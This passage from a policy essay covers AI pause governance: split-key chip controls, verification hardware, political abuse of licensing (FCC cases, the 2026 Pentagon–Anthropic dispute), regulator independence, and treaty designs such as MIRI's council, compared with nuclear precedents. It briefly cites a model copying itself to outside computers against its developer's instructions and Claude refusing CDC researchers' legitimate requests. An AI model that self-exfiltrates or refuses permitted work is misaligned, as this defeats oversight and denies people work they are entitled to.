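and gives each holder one point on the curve. For *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the values of *y* are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three points fix the whole curve. If the first, third and fifth holders combine theirs, they can calculate its height at *x* = 0, which is the key:

10 × 15/8 − 22 × 5/4 + 42 × 3/8 = 7

Two holders who combine their points learn nothing useful about the key. The curve *y* = 10 − 2*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup> also passes through the first and third points, so the key could be 10 or any other number. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

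This method has a weakness for controlling chips, because once three holders have combined their shares, whoever sees the result has the full key and could use it again alone. A better design would give each holder a separate key, and the chip would count their signatures. Every order would name particular chips, a new limit and an expiry date, so nobody could reuse it for something else.

Suppose the five holders are the regulator, a court, the legislature's audit office, a scientific body and an association of chip owners. To disable Larkfield's chips, the regulator has to persuade two others. If each holder independently had a 5 per cent chance of approving an abusive order, at least three would approve it about 0.12 per cent of the time. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being available and willing to sign in a real emergency, at least three would sign 99 per cent of the time. Requiring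 all five signatures would make abuse less likely, but a justified order would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

These figures depend on the holders being independent. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. Two agencies would each have held half of every key, but both belonged to the executive branch, under the same president. The split did not reassure critics, a researcher found a flaw in the design, and the project failed. If one politician can dismiss three of the five holders, splitting the key gives Larkfield little protection.

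The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody signs. If chips keep their current limits until three holders agree to a change, refusing to sign cannot shut Larkfield down. But if they need new signatures every month to keep running, three holders can disable them by not signing, and under a four-of-five rule two could. Monthly renewal gives stronger control over stolen chips, but a technical failure or a political dispute could stop lawful work at thousands of companies.

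### What is ready in 2026

The cryptography is much more mature than the chips that would have to use it.

| Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now, with long precedents in other fields |
| Tamper-evident logs and split keys | In routine use elsewhere |
| Remote location checks | Demonstrated on H100 chips; depend on keeping each chip's key secret |
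| Pass-or-fail checks using Confidential Computing | Tried in pilots; not proven secure against a determined government |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for faked results |
| Separate monitoring processors added to existing chips | Still in development |
| Chips that obey several signatories | Proposals only |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that remote enforcement through chips is "highly speculative" and "unproven". It also finds that today's commercial security features still fall well short of what a treaty would need, though the gap is narrowing. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one type of monitoring processor in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on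 secure chip controls in general and thought ideal versions would take two to five more years.

Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

A pause that began in 2027 would therefore rely mainly on human inspectors, interviews and intelligence agencies, which have the most access to secrets and a record of misusing it. The law could let the most intrusive powers expire as technical replacements become available. For example, inspectors might lose the right to read Larkfield's training data once a pass-or-fail system had survived a year of public attempts to break it. This would give companies a reason to help build the replacement, and officials who wanted to keep reading the data would have to explain why the new system was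 not good enough.

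## Keeping governments from using approvals for political ends

Sealed computers and split keys can limit what inspectors can see and switch off, but they can't make an official decide Larkfield's application fairly, or at all. Suppose Larkfield applies to train its next model, and a week later its founder criticises the president on television. An official who wants to punish her can leave the application undecided, because a refusal would give Larkfield a decision to challenge in court.

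### Pressure without a refusal

The easiest method is delay. The official can ask for another test, then for a clarification of the results, without ever refusing approval. He can also call Larkfield's lawyer and mention that the agency may take another look at the company's older models. If he does offer approval, he can attach conditions that have nothing to do with safety, such as dropping a lawsuit. He can also help an ally by licensing a friendlier competitor in three weeks, so that Larkfield loses customers without the agency taking any action against it.

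A company that loses one customer can look for others, but only the agency can issue the licence. Suppose the new model would earn Larkfield $1 million a week, and a lawsuit it is certain to win would take 40 weeks. Larkfield would lose $40 million in sales during the lawsuit. If the official would accept a concession costing $4 million, giving in is ten times cheaper. Other companies will notice, so the official may need to pressure only one of them.

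### Broadcasting licences

American television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and must renew it regularly. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon predicted "damnable, damnable problems" for the paper on a White House tape and noted that its owner had television licences to renew. By early January, groups that included some of Nixon's political supporters had challenged the renewal of the company's two Florida stations. Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, wrote in her memoirs that defending the licences cost more than $1 million and that the company's share price fell by more than half.

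The company kept both licences. The tape records what Nixon wanted but does not show that he organised the challenges, which anyone could legally file. The Post company suffered the losses even though the FCC never ruled against it.

In January 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed. The CBS complaint was about the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, and Trump was already suing the network over the same interview. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. In May the FCC missed its informal 180-day target for a decision. Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million in early July, and the FCC approved the merger about three weeks later. Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and to have no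 diversity programmes.

Carr said the lawsuit was unrelated to the review, and he defended the promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Critics inferred that Paramount had paid for its approval. The timing is consistent with a bargain but does not prove one.

In September 2025 Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, and he urged local stations to stop showing the programme. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion merger, dropped the programme, and ABC suspended it for several days. Carr argued that broadcasters use public airwaves and must serve the public interest, and denied threatening anyone's licence. Nexstar said it had made the decision itself, and it is only an inference that the pending merger influenced it.

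The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, that a regulator may not use threats to make companies punish someone else's speech. That case concerned a New York official appointed by a Democratic governor. The ruling helps people who are willing to sue, but a company with a merger or licence pending has a strong reason not to.

### A share of chip sales

Governments can also attach financial conditions to an approval. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Officials said in July that they would grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

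Officials argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that a payment did not make the chip safer if it endangered national security, and that there was no reason to withhold the licence if it posed no danger. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications, but the two companies best placed to challenge the arrangement had agreed to it. In December Trump announced a 25 per cent share for a more powerful chip, the H200.

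A licensing law for AI could forbid the licensing agency from accepting money, shares or any other benefit beyond a published fee. It should also let someone other than the applicant sue over violations, since an applicant that has just received its licence is unlikely to complain.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department was about contracts, but it is useful evidence about licensing because the lawsuits revealed emails and internal memos that outsiders rarely see.

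Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department wanted it available for "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court noted that a company can hardly be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

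Anthropic publicly refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. The statute he later cited covers only certain national security systems and does not authorise such a boycott.

Hegseth argued that no private company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty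 when it reserves control over lawful uses. Such uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, and the court agreed that the department was free to do so.

On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court found that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the department has installed it. It also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

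A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought they did not matter. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided as of November 20, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree.

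A judge reviewed the evidence and found political retaliation. But the appeals court rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments about a designation that Hegseth made on the same day.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. Their agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. A company waiting for a licence could not replace lost income this way, because it would not be allowed to sell the new model to anyone.

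### Approvals without a licensing law

The US government restricted new models in mid-2026 without a licensing law. Trump's June executive order on voluntary reviews says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration had requested this restriction. OpenAI complied, but said this should not become the long-term default.

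In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials made requests and companies felt unable to refuse.

There was a genuine security reason to give some users access first. Anthropic's Mythos models are good at finding software flaws, so it makes sense to let defenders use them before hackers can. But whoever picks the first users also decides which businesses can repair their systems first.

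Requests can serve other purposes too. In autumn 2026 the White House asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute, without issuing an order that a court could examine. Anthropic stopped the institute's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 until the White House reversed its position after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

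Suspicion of such informal control exists in both parties. The investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials told him AI would be a business for two or three large companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund start-ups. His account, quoted in a PJ Media opinion piece, is his own paraphrase of private meetings. Anyone drafting a law should assume that a president they distrust will eventually use it.

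### Named risks and written reasons

Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model only for one of four named risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's two court cases show how much such a limit depends on its wording. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

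Officials could also stretch the meaning of "loss of control", one of Amodei's four risks. They might argue that a model trained to refuse some government orders is out of control. A better definition would describe the harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers against its developer's instructions. The law could also bar officials from ever treating a company's speech or political activity as evidence of risk.

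Even a precise list leaves room for pretexts. Almost any powerful model can help with cyberattacks, so an official could block Larkfield's model for a danger he accepted in a competitor's. He should have to explain why he treated the two models differently.

Written reasons would help expose such inconsistencies. Before Hegseth could use the statute in the California case, he had to state in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also had to notify Congress. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. The department did not state in the memo or the letters to Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered.

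Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This helped Anthropic prove retaliation, but a more careful official would have left it out. Reasons are most useful when officials must give them before acting, because officials then cannot invent better ones for the lawsuit. The law could make any order invalid until the company has received the reasons for it.

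### Deadlines and courts

The law also needs a deadline for decisions, because officials could otherwise avoid giving reasons by never deciding. Federal courts can already order an agency to act when it has "unreasonably delayed", but judges tend to be patient with agencies and usually order them only to make a decision, without saying what it should be. Officials can also restart the time limit by declaring an application incomplete.

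If a missed deadline counted as approval or refusal, an understaffed or hostile agency could decide an application by doing nothing. A safer rule would transfer the application to someone else, such as a judge or a second team of evaluators, while the existing limits stayed in force.

A judge who takes over needs to understand the technical evidence, but the legal standard may matter more. Both courts in the Anthropic dispute considered an incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court treated the refusals as support for the Pentagon's fears. It asked only whether those fears were reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour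 because the case concerned national security. Under that standard, better technical advice might not have changed its decision.

The law could have judges decide factual questions for themselves, such as whether a company can alter a model after delivery, with help from an independent expert who has a security clearance. Judges would give more weight to the agency's view of how much risk the public should accept.

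The court also has to be fast. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, calling the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even on an expedited schedule, the court took until almost seven months after the designation to decide the case.

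### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by putting a commission in charge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five members with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

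On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected FTC commissioners since 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who enforce the law because they exercise the president's power, and that voters then know whom to blame. He added that agencies free of the president often become more dependent on Congress. His argument deserves weight because a commission that answered to nobody could also abuse its control over AI.

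An AI agency that wrote binding rules, issued licences and punished violations would almost certainly be exercising executive power. The president could therefore fire a commissioner for voting to approve Larkfield's application, even if the law forbade it. The party limit would offer little protection, because it caps one party's seats but doesn't require the president to fill the others. In September 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office during the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a president who can dismiss any member can end an agency's bipartisanship as well as its independence.

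Formal independence has already proved limited in practice. Within days of Trump's order against Anthropic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped using Claude, even though Congress designed both agencies to be independent.

The Supreme Court left open whether the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and some specialised courts can keep their protection against presidential firings. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office while her case continued (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The possible exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the history of America's early national banks, so an AI regulator would struggle to claim it.

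Congress can still write the limits into the law and leave the most serious decisions to federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss. Justice Neil Gorsuch recommended a similar division in his concurring opinion, because agencies now hold legislative and judicial powers, which the president also controls. Members of a scientific board that only published findings might also keep their protection from dismissal, since the board would not exercise executive power. It could not license Larkfield, but it could announce that Larkfield had passed every test, which would make further delay harder to defend.

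### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, but they cannot order an agency to grant a licence. They are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that the firings were illegal but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued, because Trump could give notice and fire them again.

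The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be harder for a president to control. It could examine every application and publish how long each took, but it could not make the approval decisions itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an officer it can remove.

An audit might still miss an instruction to hold Larkfield's file if the official gave it aloud, but an employee who heard it could report it. Federal employees who suffer retaliation normally turn to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2025 Trump fired the special counsel and a member of the board, and for much of that year the board had too few members to decide appeals. An AI law should therefore let whistleblowers sue in an ordinary court. It should also let them show confidential evidence to congressional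 committees and to the judge hearing the company's case.

### Equally capable AI

Amodei also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that action. He suggests adding this to administrative law, due process rights or the right to a lawyer. As the head of an AI company in a dispute with the government, he has a stake in the idea, but it addresses a real imbalance. If the agency's model found 400 possible flaws in Larkfield's application overnight, a small legal team with a weaker model might need months to answer them.

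The right would be hard to guarantee during a pause. The government might be using a model that is too dangerous to release, or one that Larkfield's biggest competitor built. Larkfield's lawyers could use the model in a secure room, without being able to copy it, and neither the agency nor the competitor should see their questions. The law would also have to count a long delay as adverse action, because otherwise the right would not apply when an official doesn't respond.

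### Testing the safeguards on a stalled application

Larkfield's founder criticised the president a week after Larkfield applied for approval. The table uses invented dates to compare a weak law with a stronger one.

| Day | Under a weak law | Under a stronger law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield applies | Larkfield applies |
| 10 | The agency can still request more information at any time | The agency's right to request missing information ends |
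| 60 | The target date passes without a decision | The agency must decide, with written reasons, or the case goes to a judge |
| 105 | The application is still "under review" | The judge rules, with advice from a technical expert |
| 240 | Larkfield sues over the delay | |
| 420 | A court orders the agency to decide, and it refuses a licence | |

Larkfield's idle data centre costs it $2 million a month. Under the stronger law, the 45 days after the deadline cost it $3 million. Under the weak law, the 360 days after the target date cost it $24 million, almost half its annual revenue, and it still has to appeal against the refusal.

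Larkfield may also want to prove that the delay was political. Suppose the agency has handled 20 comparable applications, three of them from companies that had criticised the president, and those three took longest. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,140, which would justify a close look at the agency's emails. But only a few companies can train frontier models. If there were only five applicants, two of them critics, the chance of both critics waiting longest would be 1 in 10, which is weak evidence of political bias. In an industry this small, a court needs internal messages or a whistleblower more than statistics.

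A careful official could meet every deadline and still favour Larkfield's competitor. He might refuse Larkfield a licence on day 59 because of a cyber risk, citing a demanding test that the competitor never had to take. The judge should be able to see the competitor's file in private and ask why the agency treated the two companies differently. If the agency had no good answer, a court-appointed evaluator could give both models the same test.

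The judge should not award Larkfield a licence as compensation, because its model might be dangerous. A company with a weak application could also criticise the president first and then call every safety question retaliation. If the delay was political but the safety evidence is incomplete, the court could order a new assessment within 30 days and make the agency pay Larkfield for the lost time.

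None of this helps if Larkfield gives in early. On day 20 its investors might persuade the founder to apologise, and the licence might arrive a week later, well before any deadline. The agency's records would show only an unusually fast approval. An auditor would have to interview Larkfield to find out what happened, and Larkfield would have a reason to stay quiet because it will soon need approval for its next model.

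## Dividing control among countries

An American agency could treat Larkfield fairly and still be unable to stop a company abroad from training the same model. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer in some other country might take a couple of years to catch up. A long pause therefore needs many countries, and each will want to know who could overrule it.

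### The council in MIRI's treaty

MIRI's draft treaty puts an Executive Council in charge. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others, but the draft sets no criteria for a seat. All "proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", but the term seems to cover most of the council's work. Each member can also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's permanent staff.

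| Matter | Rule | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General, who heads the staff | The council appoints one for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her | The post stays empty, or an unwanted head stays |
| Budget | Only council members pay, in shares they set themselves | The staff have no agreed budget |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | The council approves it | No inspection |
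| Training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in any member country | American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing | The run does not start |
| Sale of equipment for making AI chips | The council approves it | No sale |
| Finding that a country broke the treaty | The council decides | No finding |
| Amendment | The council agrees by consensus | The treaty stays as it is |

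Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly. They also think the arrangement reflects reality, because no AI treaty would work without both the United States and China. That is probably right, but the consensus rule also lets each of them block an inspection of itself. If China found signs of a secret data centre in Nevada and asked for a challenge inspection, the United States could vote no and stop it. Drafters should instead copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

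China could still use its own satellites and spies, since the treaty lets both countries run independent verification. An American refusal would also look suspicious. But other governments would have to decide how to respond without knowing what was in the building.

The rules on the Director-General have a similar weakness. If he favoured one country, that country could apparently block his recall until his term ended. Only the Director-General can change the limits in an emergency, so the treaty would also lack its fastest response while the post was empty. Because only council members pay, either of them could cripple the inspections by withholding its share. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, every member country contributes.

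### What other countries would gain and lose

Other members would get some protection from a race that they can't control. They could keep using existing AI models and buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, and they wouldn't have to pay towards the inspections. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection or make a formal complaint about another country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Each would also have a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict. The council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

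Suppose Larkfield were a Canadian company that wanted to train a medical model with 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would have to come to its data centre and sign their approval, and either could refuse. The Canadian government would have no vote. The Coalition Technical Body could exempt medical models from the usual procedure, but either council member could veto the exemption.

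A seat on the council would not give Canada the same powers as the United States and China. The article on training approvals names those two countries rather than the council's members, so Canadian inspectors would still have no right to approve training runs in Texas or Shanghai. Canada would also have no right to all the information the staff collect, because that rule covers only the same two countries. A drafter who wants to share power would have to change those articles as well as the council's membership.

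Amendments to MIRI's treaty would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, even for countries that objected. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. A country that disliked an amendment to MIRI's treaty could leave, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

### Taiwan and countries that stay out

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and according to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of advanced logic chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would be unlikely to accept it as a separate member. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

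The nuclear precedent doesn't solve a larger problem, the legal status of Taiwan's chip industry. MIRI's treaty allows only members to own AI chips or the means to make them, and sales of chip-making equipment to anyone else would be refused by default. Unless a side agreement said otherwise, every member would regard Taiwan's largest industry as unlawful. China could veto decisions about that industry, and might demand political concessions in return for consent. The side agreement should therefore give TSMC the same right to equipment as a company in a member country, and neither council member should be able to cancel the agreement alone.

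Countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips. They would also need the Coalition Technical Body's authorisation to import any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

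A member could use force without asking the council first. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members would promise not to retaliate, but non-members would not be bound by that promise, because international law generally does not bind a country to a treaty it has not accepted. Scher and colleagues justify early strikes as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. That reading is contested because the Charter's wording is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

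### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In March, a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan by a group of advisers. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the plan's ideas.

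The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. If countries could run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the material. Inspection work would also bore the best scientists, so the inspectors might know less than the people they were watching. The report proposed that an international authority own or control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country that ran an enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a government seized those on its territory, other countries would be warned and still have plants of their own.

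Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. After the bombs were gone, the Americans would still know how to make them. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority, and the veto was their main protection against being outvoted. Stalin already had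 a secret bomb programme, and he might have refused any terms. In December 1946 ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

MIRI's treaty avoids two of the conditions that Moscow disliked, because both great powers would keep a veto and would have to declare their chips within the same 120 days. Private companies would keep their data centres, which makes the treaty easier to accept but dependent on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's group distrusted.

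The American head start remains a problem. American companies could keep selling the strong models they already have, so Chinese leaders might think the treaty would freeze their country in second place. Americans might object that the treaty would give up their lead, which Scher and colleagues concede. Both objections have some force, because the United States would keep its advantage in existing models but lose the chance to extend it.

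### Two classes of nuclear state

The nuclear treaty that succeeded was openly unequal. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

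The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having them. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the five members the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

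MIRI's treaty would be fairer in one respect, because the same training limits would apply to the United States, China and everyone else. Its inequality lies in who makes the decisions. There the IAEA does better. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats, which countries fill in two ways:

- Each year the outgoing board designates 13 members, mainly the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, with every region represented. The largest nuclear powers therefore keep their seats.
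- The agency's General Conference, where every member country has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each region has a fixed number of these seats.

No member of the board has a veto, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions. In June 2025 the board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations, even though Russia and China voted against. The board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto sanctions there. Scher and colleagues say that their council emulates this board, but the two bodies have little in common, because the council needs two countries to agree on everything, while the board's 35 members vote.

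### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's September plan would begin with companies in democratic countries and bring in authoritarian governments later, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), argues that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments such as China's to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. Anyone who accepts that has a good reason to object to MIRI's council, which would give the Chinese government a veto over AI research in every member country.

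Democracies also control most of the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the September essay urged Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, stop smugglers, and keep Chinese users from renting computing power abroad.

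A coalition can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose it is six months ahead and China continues at full speed. If the coalition stopped completely, China would catch up in six months. If it worked at half speed, China would need a year to catch up, but the coalition would make six months of normal progress in that time. Either way, slowing down would gain the coalition six months. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but gaining that much time would require chip controls that lengthen the lead or a slowdown by China too. He accepts that global pacing will require China's cooperation, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported.

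The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, objects that a closed group of states would struggle with verification and legitimacy. A biological weapon made with AI would threaten people whatever their government's politics, and a coalition has no right to inspect laboratories in countries it excludes. Power inside the coalition would also be unequal, because most frontier companies are American. The White House has asked those companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which shows that even a close ally can lose access.

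### What China proposes

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. In an accompanying action plan, China called for sharing AI with developing countries, common standards and a central role for the United Nations. The plan did not include training limits, inspectors with a right of entry or penalties. Such an organisation could help poorer countries benefit from AI, but it couldn't enforce a pause.

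The United Nations has traditionally been China's preferred place for such talks, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). An assembly with equal votes would give developing countries far more influence than MIRI's council would, and China, which courts many of them, would probably gain as well. In February 2025, China launched a network as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. According to the same paper, the network's main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not seem set up to test frontier models itself. China might therefore need a new institution to supply inspectors for a treaty.

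Responding to Amodei's September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The complaint is partly fair, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking the US government to deny it chips. But Chinese officials also have a reason to treat all chip controls as hostile, because Chinese companies want the chips.

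That same weekend, Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten "political, institutional and ideological security", according to The Korea Times. Few democracies would accept ideological security as a reason to restrict a model. If a treaty required the council only to prevent "serious AI risks", a Chinese inspector might refuse to approve a model because it criticised the Communist Party. The treaty should list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a banned training method or too much compute.

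### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit it. When President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

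According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Doing so would be useful preparation for any treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need tests that both trust.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also told reporters that minimal safeguards would be good, but when they asked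 what he meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil o AI*).

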